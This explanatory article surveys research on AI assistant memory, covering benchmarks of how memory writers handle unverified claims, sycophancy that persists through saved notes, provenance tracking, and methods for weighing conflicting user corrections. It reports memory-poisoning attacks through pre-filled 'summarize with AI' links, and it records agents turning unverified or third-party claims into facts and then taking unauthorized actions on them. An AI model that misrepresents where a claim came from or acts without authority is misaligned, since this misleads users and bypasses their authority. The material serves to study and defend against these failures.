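The one exception, Mem0's classic instructions running on GPT-5.5, produced no inflated notes only because it produced no notes at all from the 350 unauthorized claims. The benchmark counts this as omission and scores it separately from preservation, where the writer keeps the claim and its source ("A third-party report says that...").

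Averaged over all 49 combinations, the writers omitted 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, inflated 17.8% and preserved the source of only 8.2%. They therefore inflated about two-thirds of the unauthorized claims they kept. The share inflated ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but much of that gap arises because GPT-5.5 saved so little.

Omitting a claim is safe in the narrow sense that the assistant can't act on it, but the assistant also can't check it, ask about it, or mention it to somebody who could decide. The same writers also lost nearly four in ten of the claims that users had stated themselves, so the omissions weren't limited to claims that lacked authority.

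A further experiment separated omission from inflation. The team marked the claim and required the writer to save it. Omission mostly disappeared, but inflated notes rose from 21.6% to 55.8% of all cases. When the team also told the writer to preserve who had made the claim, how certain the source was and whether the user had endorsed it, inflation fell to 9.9%, and the writer saved about as many claims.

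Zhan and colleagues' results seem more hopeful than their conclusion that the main weakness lies in the underlying models. A plain instruction removed more than four fifths of the inflated notes, and most of the product instructions they adapted weren't that explicit. A company could get most of this improvement in an afternoon, though one inflated note in ten is still too many where money is involved.

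#### What the assistant then does

The second test skipped the writing stage. The team gave seven models a finished note and a later request, and counted how often each model took the action that the note's source didn't permit. They also counted how often each model completed the same action when the user had authorized it.

| What the model received | Took the unauthorized action | Completed the authorized one |
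|---|---|---|
| Note stripped of its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note that names its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Stripped note with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Every note given the strictest label that any source in the conversation implies | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Stripped note with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note that names its source, with the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

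The two figures in the top row are nearly equal because the stripped notes are identical, so the models had no way to tell the cases apart. Only the correct labels led the models to treat authorized and unauthorized actions differently. The general warning and the strictest label reduced both equally, as general timidity would.

The second row matters most for current products. When Unblocked can't verify a correction, for example, it saves the correction under the user's name. In this test, naming the source in a sentence helped, but the models still took the unauthorized action in 40.5% of cases. Evidently, a model can process the words "a third-party report says" and still use the city. Labels don't always prevent this either. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, took the unauthorized action 33.1% of the time when a stripped note had the correct label.

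The 50.3% rate comes from cases where the note was already in the store and in front of the model, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate for a working assistant. A third test ran the whole process, from conversation to note to action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes and acted on them. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each note came from, and software turned the speaker's role into a label. The assistant took the unauthorized action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 authorized tasks without labels and 140 with them.

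Zero out of 350 is a strong result, but all 350 cases came from the same 50 conversations, so the real rate could be a few percent. The assistant finished only 40% of the tasks the user had authorized, partly because the writer had saved the necessary claim in just 256 of the 350 cases, and a label can't help when the claim is missing.

### Words the user never wrote

AuthMem-Bench assumes that the software correctly identifies who said what, and that anything in the user's turn comes from the user. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were already exploiting this assumption.

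Some websites have a button that offers to summarize the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. In the cases Microsoft's security researchers collected, the message contained both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The researchers looked at links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies were real businesses doing marketing, and one sold security products.

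Once such an instruction is in memory, the assistant treats it as the user's own preference. After a demonstration with a made-up website, the list of saved memories included the site as a trusted source. Microsoft didn't count how many of the 50 prompts produced a saved note. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier.

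The benchmark's rule would mark such a note as authorized because the request came from the user's account and in the user's turn. Every signal in the top row of the table is genuine. The software also needs to distinguish words she typed from words a link supplied, and it is well placed to do so because it filled in the message. Asking her to confirm before saving anything from a pre-filled message would largely solve this problem with little effort.

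### Whether a tool result carries more weight than plain text

Memory can make weak claims look official. When an assistant saves a guess, the memory tool later returns it as a record with an identifier and a date, so it looks like something retrieved from a database. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether this format changes a model's answers.

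The task was deliberately artificial. Claude Opus 5 had to choose an item's color code from three options or abstain. The conversation contained only an unsupported claim about the code, which was usually wrong. When the claim appeared in an earlier assistant message, the model never gave the wrong code in 22 usable trials. When it appeared in a tool result, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24. The gap was smaller in a repeat run four days later, with wrong codes in 0 of 24 trials for the assistant message and 7 of 24 for the tool result.

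The third study casts doubt on what looked like a clear yes, because it showed that the tool format wasn't necessary. This time the user's message announced that two records would follow, one as a tool result and one as plain text, and told the model to inspect both. The model accepted the false code from plain text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool result in 57 of 60. The model may trust whatever the user has directed it to consult, which in the earlier studies was the tool's record. That would fit all three studies, but Bronder's design can't confirm it, and the results come from one model on one task.

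Two other findings are more directly relevant to memory. In one version, the tool result carried extra fields, including one that marked the claim as unchecked. The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, and it accepted correct codes less often. Labels succeeded in AuthMem-Bench, but those labels governed what an assistant may do, while this one was a caution among ten fields of metadata. Bronder was also measuring which claims the model accepted, which is closer to reliability than to authority. In a separate run, the model had a tool for checking the assignment, used it in all 144 conversations, and never gave a wrong code. For facts, giving the model a way to check a claim seems to help more than warning it that the claim is unchecked.

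### Tracing a note back to where it came from

A label is only as reliable as the record of where the information came from, and that record can be lost in stages. Suppose the assistant reads a customer's email and uses it in a summary of the week's refund questions. A month later, it uses the summary to write a guide for new staff. The guide is the assistant's own work and doesn't mention the email.

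*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system designed for this problem. Each note has a cryptographic signature that shows whether a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source wrote it, and that makes later tampering detectable. The signature doesn't flag the staff guide, though, because the assistant did write it. So each note also lists the earlier notes that influenced it, with a weight for how strongly each did. If an unbroken chain of strong links leads back to outside text, the new note is treated as untrusted too. The assistant may still recall the note and talk about it, but the software blocks any sensitive action, such as a payment, that relies on it.

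At the 40-person company, the assistant could therefore tell a new employee that a customer once mentioned 90 days, but it couldn't issue a refund on that basis.

Ouyang and Hou tested the design against three kinds of memory attack in a scripted simulation without live models. Signatures alone stopped one kind, and adding the chain of influence stopped all three. In six banking tasks with a live model, deliberately set up to be vulnerable, the attack succeeded every time both without protection and with signatures alone, and never with the full system. These tests are small and were run by the mechanism's inventors, but signatures alone fail for a logical reason that would hold in a larger test.

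The weights are the weak point, because somebody has to estimate how much one text influenced another. In the simulation, the estimates shrank with each rewriting. A cut-off of 0.30 was low enough to catch outside text after one step, but after five steps it had to be 0.10 or less. A lower cut-off presumably also blocks more notes that outside text influenced only slightly.

Provenance also doesn't establish who has authority over what. A perfect record would show that the entry "Releases go out on Tuesday" came from Ben's account and that he didn't base it on any other entry in the memory store. The company would still have to tell the software that Ana decides the release day.

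### Juniors who know better

One objection to strict roles is that they can make the assistant ignore someone who is right. Suppose Ben, who is new and has no say over releases, used to work for the payment provider and knows that it is about to start blocking changes on Thursdays. If the assistant accepts corrections about releases only from Ana, it will ignore Ben's and keep planning for Thursday. People close to the work often see mistakes first, and they may stop reporting them if nothing happens.

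The complaint is right about some systems, but it confuses having the authority to decide with being heard. Under the rules of AuthMem-Bench, the assistant may store a claim that lacks authority and cite it with its source, but it can't take a protected action on that basis until someone with authority approves. So it can save "Ben said on Monday that the provider will block changes on Thursdays", look for the provider's announcement, and raise the matter when Ana next plans a release. If she moves the day because of Ben's information, she is the one who authorizes the change. Ben's inexperience is no reason to discount what he knows about a former employer.

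This only works if the assistant keeps what Ben said and shows it to Ana. The memory writers in AuthMem-Bench left out three quarters of the claims that lacked authority and usually lost the source of those they kept. Those claims came from tools, documents and the assistant itself, so the figures don't transfer directly to junior staff. Still, a company that marks its juniors' statements as unauthorized and changes nothing else should expect the memory writer to leave out many of them. The company needs to instruct the writer to keep the source, and it needs a way to get the note to the person who can act on it.

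It also helps to require authority only for decisions, such as a release day or a refund period. Anyone can point out a mistake, such as a dead link or an outdated build command, and the assistant can check it. Where authority is needed, the company can assign it by subject rather than seniority. If Ben looks after the test server, he decides when it restarts, and the assistant should save his word on that over Ana's, even if she is more senior.

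## When a user's correction is likely to be true

A user's reliability varies by subject at least as much as their authority does. Ben may be an excellent source on the payment provider he used to work for but a poor one on the release day at a company he has just joined. An assistant that gave him a single trust score would trust him too little about the provider and too much about the release day.

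### What a person is in a position to know

Users are reliable sources on their own preferences and on what they have just seen. A user knows better than anyone whether she likes short answers, although she may not foresee every case the preference will affect. If a developer tells the assistant that the build stopped with an error about a missing file, it should believe her. If she adds that last night's update caused the error, she may be guessing. Many corrections contain both an observation and an explanation, so the assistant can save the observation and check the explanation.

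People are less reliable on matters they can't check. A user who believes that antibiotics cure colds may have taken some and felt better within a week. She probably remembers that correctly, but most colds clear up in about a week anyway, and she can't know whether she would have recovered as quickly without the pills.

How much an assistant should trust a correction also depends on how reliable the assistant is on the same subject. As an invented example, suppose a user answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, the assistant answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of the questions, with the user right on 4% (0.80 × 0.05) and the assistant right on 19% (0.95 × 0.20), so the user's corrections will be right only about one time in six. On questions where the assistant can only guess, such as whether the user's company releases on Thursdays,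 it will be right half the time, and the same user's corrections will be right 80% of the time. A sensible policy for medical claims would therefore work badly for facts about the office.

Models don't reliably make this comparison, because they tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a habit known as sycophancy.

### After the assistant saves a bad claim

A model that agrees with a mistake gives one bad answer. If it also saves the mistake to memory, later conversations can rely on it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this persistent sycophancy. Its benchmark, PASB, has 1,600 tasks. In each, a user makes a questionable claim in a five-turn conversation. The software then wipes the history and asks three neutral questions in a new conversation, so the claim can carry over only in notes that the agent chose to write.

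In one task, the user insists that nobody should discard anything from a cluttered room and that every item should be cataloged and stored. In the second conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention this method. The agent had saved the method as the user's preference, and it told the client to catalog everything. The user can keep their own belongings, but that preference isn't evidence of what would help someone else.

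Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on sixteen models in two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, which gave 50,604 usable runs. Another model graded the later answers for four kinds of failure, such as siding with the claim or treating it as fact. Averaged over the four, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't, since an agent can arrive at the same bad advice without a saved note.

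The grading is somewhat rough. Half the tasks come from disputes on an online advice forum and treat the top comment as the correct answer, so some of the "wrong" claims are just minority opinions. On a sample that people had also graded, the grading model's scores were within one point of theirs, on a five-point scale, for 88% of answers.

Newer models fail much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four developers, the rate was still higher with a saved claim (40.8%) than without one (16.8%).

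#### Wording decides much of what gets saved

The benchmark presents each claim in four ways, and how often the agents saved it varied widely with the presentation. In Hermes-Agent, the agents saved a claim in 23% of runs when the user offered it as a passing opinion and in 74% when the user presented it as a note they had written. In OpenClaw, the agents saved claims presented as opinions in 7% of runs and those presented as repeatable procedures in 77%.

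An assistant has some reason to save a correction stated as a standing rule, because the user probably wants it kept. For a preference, that is nearly all the assistant needs to know. But the underlying claim was the same in each wording, so the wording gave no information about whether it was true. An assistant that saves "our procedure is to ship on Tuesday" and ignores "I think we ship on Tuesday" is deciding what to save by how confident the user sounds.

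The agents also strengthened claims while writing them down. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, by turning an opinion into a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure. In 25.0%, the agent dropped the attribution.

#### Whether saving is the cause

The agents decided for themselves what to save, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the gap between 68.1% and 35.6% may not all be harm caused by saving. A persuasive claim or an easily persuaded model would produce more saved notes and more bad answers even if the notes had no effect.

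Mao and colleagues' narrower comparisons suggest that this explains only part of the gap. Runs with a saved claim failed 28.4 points more often than other runs of the same task, and 25.3 points more often than other runs of the same model in the same framework. Neither comparison holds both the task and the model fixed, because each model attempted each task only once per framework. A model prone to accepting a particular claim might save it, but might also have repeated it without the note. Isolating the notes' effect would require planting them at random. Still, only the notes carried information from the first conversation to the second, so it would be surprising if they had no effect.

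#### Four remedies

The team tried four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, which was already one of the less susceptible. The table shows failure rates before and after each remedy. The first three rows cover follow-up questions in the same domain as the claim, and the last row covers all follow-up questions.

| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | 37.9% → 35.1% |
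| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3% → 30.3% | 37.9% → 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 36.3% → 27.8% | 37.9% → 29.4% |
| A strong instruction tells the agent beforehand not to save the claim | 35.3% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 29.9% |

An agent that treats every note in memory as unverified may also doubt that Chloe likes short answers. This approach looks best on the benchmark, which doesn't measure that drawback. The general warning in AuthMem-Bench had the same drawback.

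The strong instruction reduced the failure rate to that of runs with no saved claim, even though the agents still saved the claim in about 14% of runs. (A weaker warning helped much less.) Similarly, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in memory after the user asked for the note to be corrected or deleted. So having fewer notes can't fully explain the benefit. The remaining notes were probably more careful, and fewer of them overstated the claim after the strong instruction.

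### How notes lose the other side of the argument

A model may resist a mistake in conversation and then accept the same mistake from a note. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to the step that extracts notes from a conversation. Its benchmark, MIST, has 598 questions about science, medicine and morality, each paired with an invented conversation in which a user's misconception points to a particular wrong answer. A model answers each question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that was right with no history switched to the user's wrong answer when given the conversation or the notes.

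On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from Mem0. On science and medicine, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to 3.5%. The moral questions offer only two answers, and the user supports the wrong one with a general principle, which may make a model easier to persuade.

The full conversation contains both the user's claim and the assistant's reply, but Mem0 mostly extracts what the user said. Bensal and colleagues tested this by varying the assistant's replies. With Mem0's notes, the later model switched 43.7% of the time when the assistant had supported the user's moral misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had objected. The objection had almost no effect because it hadn't reached the notes. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, objecting reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

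A shortened record of a conversation can still include the assistant's objection. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of similar length that covered both speakers, the switching rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate test of recall rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. They don't recommend summaries as a finished design, because theirs couldn't reconcile new information with old. But a memory writer could at least record "the user believes X; the assistant disagreed because Y".

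The rate also depends on how software introduces the text to the model. When the team presented the whole conversation as memories, the rate on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal introduction. A remark seems to influence a model more when it is labeled as memory.

Keeping the full history isn't a complete solution, at least for small models. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of factual questions correctly with no memory and 30.6% with the full past dialogue. In one example, a user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Two of the benchmark's five tasks require the model to use what it remembers, for instance to make a recommendation, so a model can't do well by ignoring its memory.

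In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report far higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median was 97% on questions where a stored belief could bias the answer and 53% on questions where memories from an unrelated part of the user's life could intrude. But they built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The test shows that nearly every model has this weakness and can't show how often ordinary notes trigger it.

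### Suggestions that become the user's own words

Sometimes the user never made the claim. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, on assistant suggestions that the user had never acknowledged. When the agents kept a suggestion, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

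That range concerns the assistant's own proposals, so it doesn't show how often agents inflate what users tell them. It matters here because a user's testimony is good evidence about her preferences only if she actually gave it. If the assistant suggests declining all sales calls and Chloe changes the subject, a note that she wants to decline them lacks the reliability of her own statement.

Such silences are common. In a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. The study proposes keeping a ledger of who proposed each arrangement and whether the user accepted it, and adding a check before any consequential action. With notes from LangMem and a Qwen model, this reduced unauthorized actions from 44% to 8%.

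### What users know that models don't

An assistant that saves as little as possible of what users tell it would lose corrections that it couldn't have made itself. MIST found a benefit as well as a harm from users' stored beliefs. When the stored belief was correct, models that had been wrong switched to the right answer 72–87% of the time on moral questions and 38–43% on science and medicine.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much user corrections help a model improve an answer. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and made four damaged versions of each, using a different type of error for each version, such as deleting an essential step or swapping cause and effect. A model then tried to improve each of the 2,000 damaged answers,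 either on its own or with a short simulated user comment explaining the fix.

Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers without the comment and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 49.2% to 80.8% in the paper's tables (the rates in the text are lower, but the gain is similar). A comment that only said the answer was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

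These comments were correct by design, because the researchers had planted the errors. The experiment shows that a true correction contains information a model may be unable to find alone, but not how often real users are right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 pieces of critical feedback from real conversations, leaving out thanks and praise, which may be mere politeness. With the feedback, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. But success meant doing what the user had asked, which a model will do less often if it hasn't seen the request. People who checked a sample also agreed with the automatic grader only slightly more than chance.

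The real conversations are more informative about whom a correction is for. Before the test, a model checked whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% passed. Feedback that failed typically resembled that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the model's decisions in a sample. So about half of this feedback would have been a poor candidate for shared memory, even if every user had been right about what they wanted.

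### DyadMem's four conditions, applied

The annotation rules in *DyadMem* offer a practical test of which statements to keep as long-term notes. A statement must be explicit, concern the correct subject, have future value and be irreplaceable, meaning that the assistant couldn't easily look it up. Here is how some messages from the earlier examples would fare.

| Message | Explicit | Correct subject | Future value | Irreplaceable | Result |
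|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe wants short answers | Yes | Yes, if the note is about Chloe | Yes | Yes | Save |
| Ana: releases go out on Thursday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if no calendar is connected | Save, or read the calendar each time |
| Ben: releases go out on Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if no calendar is connected | The same as for Ana |
| A customer's email mentions 90 days for refunds | No, the user only forwarded it | Yes | Yes | No, if the policy is online | Don't save |
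| Antibiotics cure colds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, reference works cover it | Don't save |

The conditions work well for Chloe, whose statement is the best available evidence. They also exclude the false claim about antibiotics, but only because it concerns public knowledge, so they would exclude a true one too. Ana and Ben get identical results because none of the four conditions depends on whether a statement is true.

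The fourth condition makes this gap more important. It excludes anything the assistant could look up, which is sensible because a saved copy of the calendar can go out of date. But no source can confirm most of the facts that remain. A memory built on these rules will therefore contain many claims supported only by what someone said, so it needs to record who made each claim.

The rules help with that by requiring a note to preserve uncertainty, so that "the user suspects" doesn't become a fact and "plans to" doesn't become "has done". They also forbid the assistant from treating its own paraphrase as the user's statement. Such rules are hard to follow, though. When twenty models extracted notes from *DyadMem*'s conversations, the open-weight models found on average only 15% of the notes that annotators had marked, and the proprietary models found 18%.

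### Testing a correction before saving it

The easiest precaution is to check what is already in memory. *Uni-Mem* (2026), a system that trains a model to manage its notes, requires the model to search for duplicates, outdated entries and contradictions before it writes anything. When Ben says Tuesday, this search would find that Ana said Thursday. The assistant would then know there is a conflict to resolve before it saves Ben's version, though the search can't show which of them is right.

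#### Check a source

An outside source is the best test where one exists, and checking it can be quick, as when Copilot looks up the code that a note cites. The assistant has to distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The instructions in *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a memory design for agents that serve several users, treat a graded failure as strong evidence and a timeout or error as establishing nothing. By the same reasoning, a calendar that shows Thursday refutes Ben's claim, but a search that finds no calendar isn't evidence either way.

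Another model's judgment is a poor substitute for a source. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare pairs of answers, one written with the user's comment and one without, where only the first had fixed the problem. For answers by the large model, it preferred the fixed version in 54.6% of the artificial cases and 34% of the real ones, and it often seemed to favor polished writing instead. It did worst on problems that a similar model couldn't solve unaided, where a user's knowledge is most valuable. An assistant that saves only corrections that a model judges convincing may reject many of the best ones.

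#### Ask a question

If Ben says Tuesday and the assistant asks "Are you sure?", he will probably say yes. Asking "Where did you see that?" is more useful, because he might say it was on an old wiki page, and the assistant can then check the page's date. Asking is also the natural way to check preferences and scope, since the user is the best source for both. For example, the assistant can ask Chloe whether she wants short answers everywhere or just in this chat.

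Asking before saving also lets the user reconsider while it is still easy to keep the mistake out of memory. In MIST, when the assistant objected to a moral misconception and the user accepted the point in the same conversation, the later switching rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. In PASB, taking a claim back helped much less, with a reduction of under three points. The tests differ in several ways, but timing is a likely reason. MIST's memory systems received the whole conversation, including the change of mind, whereas PASB's agents could already have saved the claim before the user took it back.

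An assistant that asks about every remark will interrupt people and soon annoy them, so it makes sense to ask only about claims that would affect other people or lead to an action that is hard to reverse.

#### Save it as "Ben says"

When the assistant can't check a claim and the user can't add anything, it can still save the claim under the user's name. The note might read, "Ben said on June 3 that releases go out on Tuesday. He had read it on an old wiki page. I haven't checked this, and Ana has said Thursday." A colleague who sees this knows whom to ask, and the assistant can resolve the disagreement later if it finds a better source.

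But attribution doesn't stop a model from relying on the claim, as AuthMem-Bench showed. Bensal and colleagues also tried warning the model that its memories might be opinions or misconceptions. With Mem0, this reduced switching on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, still about twice the rate with summaries, and slightly lowered accuracy on the recall test. An attributed note is a reasonable way to hold a claim about the release day until Ana is available, but it isn't enough for the assistant to schedule the release.

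#### Wait for a second report

Waiting for a user to repeat a preference makes little sense. *DyadMem*'s rules treat a user's explicit statement as a strong candidate without repetition, and Chloe shouldn't have to ask twice. For a fact about the world, a second report can add evidence, but only if it is independent of the first. In PASB, the failure rate in Hermes-Agent was 49.5% when the user made the whole claim at once and reached 53.3% when the user built it up over several turns or scattered it through small talk, though this made the claim no more likely to be true. So if Ben says Tuesday three times, that should count as one report, and a colleague who heard it from Ben or from the assistant should not add a second.

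Combining reports from several people raises further problems, and often no second report will come. If Ana is the only person who follows the release schedule closely, an assistant that waits for someone else to confirm Thursday will keep drafting schedules for Wednesday.

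## What to do when users' corrections conflict

If Ana says releases go out on Thursday and Ben says Tuesday, the assistant should consider whether both could be right before deciding whom to believe. Users' corrections can conflict for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What happened | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Ben's note is from January, and the company moved releases to Thursday in March | Date the notes |
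| Both are right in different settings | The mobile app ships on Tuesday and the website on Thursday | Narrow each note to one product |
| One of them is mistaken | Ben misread the calendar | Weigh the evidence |
| They want different things | Ben would like the company to move releases to Tuesday | Use a procedure for making decisions |

It makes sense to check dates and settings first, because they can show that both corrections are right. An assistant that starts by judging who is more credible may delete a true note. Treating a mistake as a difference of opinion would be just as bad. For example, if Ben misread the calendar, users can't settle the date by voting on it.

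Some conflicts involve both a factual mistake and a request for a change. If Ben is wrong about which day is currently set and also wants a different one, the assistant can correct him and pass his suggestion on to Ana.

### When the world has changed

A note about something that can change needs two dates, one for when somebody said it and one for when it takes effect. If Ana says in May that releases will move from Tuesday to Wednesday in July, an assistant that stores only the May date may switch two months early. The assistant should also keep the old note and mark it as past, since somebody may later ask why the January release went out on a Tuesday.

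*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether MemClaw, a working product that stores memories shared by many agents, replaces old notes with new ones. The team wrote two contradictory values for each of 100 facts, such as the region where a service runs. They did this once with a short pause between the two notes and once with both at the same moment, which made 200 pairs.

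MemClaw accepted both notes in only 90 of the 200 pairs, but in all 90 it marked the older note as outdated within about six seconds. A separate filter, meant to block notes that closely resemble existing ones, rejected 206 of the 400 notes. "The service runs in Frankfurt" and "The service runs in Dublin" are almost the same sentence, so the filter can discard a correction before it reaches the contradiction check. Some of the rejections happened only because the test's text was repetitive, and Margalit and colleagues didn't separate those from the rest.

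If the company's store contained "Releases go out on Tuesday", a filter like this could throw away Ana's correction to Thursday as a duplicate. Unblocked instead replaces any existing note on the same subject. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first, or loosening the filter for notes that list their subject, attribute and value separately, and either change looks sensible.

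The team tested its own product and didn't compare it with any other system. A bigger limitation is that the test had no correct answers to check against, so the 90 successes show only that the newer note replaced the older one, not whether it should have. Keeping the newest note is right when the world has changed, but it can be wrong in each of the other three cases.

The software also has to detect that two values conflict. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" contradict each other only if the company has one release day. MemClaw checks for conflicts only in a list of attributes that it treats as having a single value. In an earlier version of the test, the team used an attribute that wasn't on the list, and MemClaw skipped the check without warning.

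### When both are right in different settings

If one user says a product ships on Tuesday and another says Thursday, both may be right because one means the mobile app and the other means the website. In that case, the assistant should keep both notes and add the product to each. This explanation is likely when each user is talking about their own work. The assistant can ask one of them which product they mean, which is quicker than estimating how reliable that user is and less likely to annoy them.

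Narrowing a note can also be a way to avoid deciding which correction is right. If Ana and Ben are working on the same release and the assistant saves "Thursday" for Ana and "Tuesday" for Ben, each will get the answer they expect, but one of them will turn up on the wrong day. A narrower scope is justified only when the settings differ, as they do when the corrections concern two products. For preferences, it is enough that the people differ, so Chloe can have short answers while Ana has long ones.

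### Weighing independent reports

Suppose the company's directors chose the release day at a meeting, so nobody in the chat can settle the question by choosing a day. If the decision were Ana's, her word would be enough. There is no calendar to check, and Ana remembers the day as Thursday, but three colleagues remember it as Tuesday.

Let *p* be the probability that a person remembers the day correctly. Assume for now that only two days are possible, that both are equally likely before anyone speaks, and that people make mistakes independently. Ana says Thursday with probability *p* if the day is Thursday and 1 − *p* if it is Tuesday. Her report of Thursday therefore multiplies the odds on Thursday by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 when *p* = 0.9.

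Every independent report multiplies the odds again, in favor of whichever day the person named. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each person gets a weight:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The assistant adds up the weights for each day and favors the day with the larger total. A user who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and a user who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the other day.

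Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how to settle disagreements among people who share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, cite them for the proof that weighting votes by reliability gives a group its best chance of being right. Shapley and Grofman also show why less reliable members deserve some weight. If two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, one of the best members alone is right 90% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the three weaker members break the tie when the two strong ones disagree.

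For the release day, the probability of Thursday is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is Ana's weight minus her colleagues' combined weight.

| Three colleagues who say Tuesday | Ana's weight | Their combined weight | Probability of Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time | 2.20 | 1.22 | 73% |
| Each right 70% of the time | 2.20 | 2.54 | 41% |
| Right 70% of the time, but all repeating one message | 2.20 | 0.85 | 79% |

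The first two rows show that raising the colleagues' reliability from 60% to 70% reverses the result, and no assistant is likely to know its users' reliability that precisely. The calculation is most useful for showing when a conflict is too close to call.

The assumption that both days start out equally likely also matters. If releases have gone out on Thursdays for years, the assistant might reasonably start at 80% for Thursday. That adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to Ana's side, which makes Thursday 74% likely even against three colleagues who are each 70% reliable. Shapley and Grofman note that a group can also require a larger majority when it would rather avoid one of the outcomes. Similarly, an assistant could require a clear margin before it overwrites a note that 40 people use.

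Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose any of the five working days is possible and people's mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong ones. Three people are then unlikely to pick the same wrong day, and three colleagues who are each right 60% of the time would make Tuesday about 85% likely, even though Ana disagrees. But mistakes are rarely that random, and when three people name the same wrong day, it is often because they read the same wrong page.

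### Three people with one source

In the last row of the table, Ben read "Tuesday" on an old wiki page and told two colleagues, who repeated it to the assistant. Ben's report and theirs are either all right or all wrong, so the three count as one. The probability that Ana is right rises from 41% to 79%, although none of the four people changed their answer.

When people's answers are partly linked, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping those whose judgments depend on each other. The assistant would treat each group as a single voter with its own reliability and add up the groups' weights. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even if some weak links between the groups remain.

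To find the groups, the assistant needs notes that record who heard the day from whom.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The weights require a value of *p* for each person, and the assistant usually has no list of correct answers to grade people against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same difficulty with patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a tool that combines answers from crowds of online workers, describes the two calculations that alternate, which are steps 2 and 3 here:

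1. Collect many questions that several people have answered, and take the majority answer to each as a first guess.
2. Compare each person's answers with the guesses, to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to people who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, three people answer ten yes-or-no questions about the company's procedures. Ana gets all ten right, Ben gets three wrong, and Chloe gets three different ones wrong. At least two of them are right on each question, so the majority answer is always correct. Without an answer key, the method correctly estimates that Ana is right 100% of the time and that Ben and Chloe are each right 70% of the time.

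Now suppose five people answer. Ana and one colleague get all ten questions right, while the other three rely on an old wiki that is wrong about four of them. The first guess is the majority answer, so the three wiki readers match it on every question. The method therefore rates them at 100% and Ana and her colleague at 60%. Step 3 then gives the wiki readers even more weight, and further rounds change nothing. The wiki readers' true accuracy is 60%, and Ana and her colleague's is 100%.

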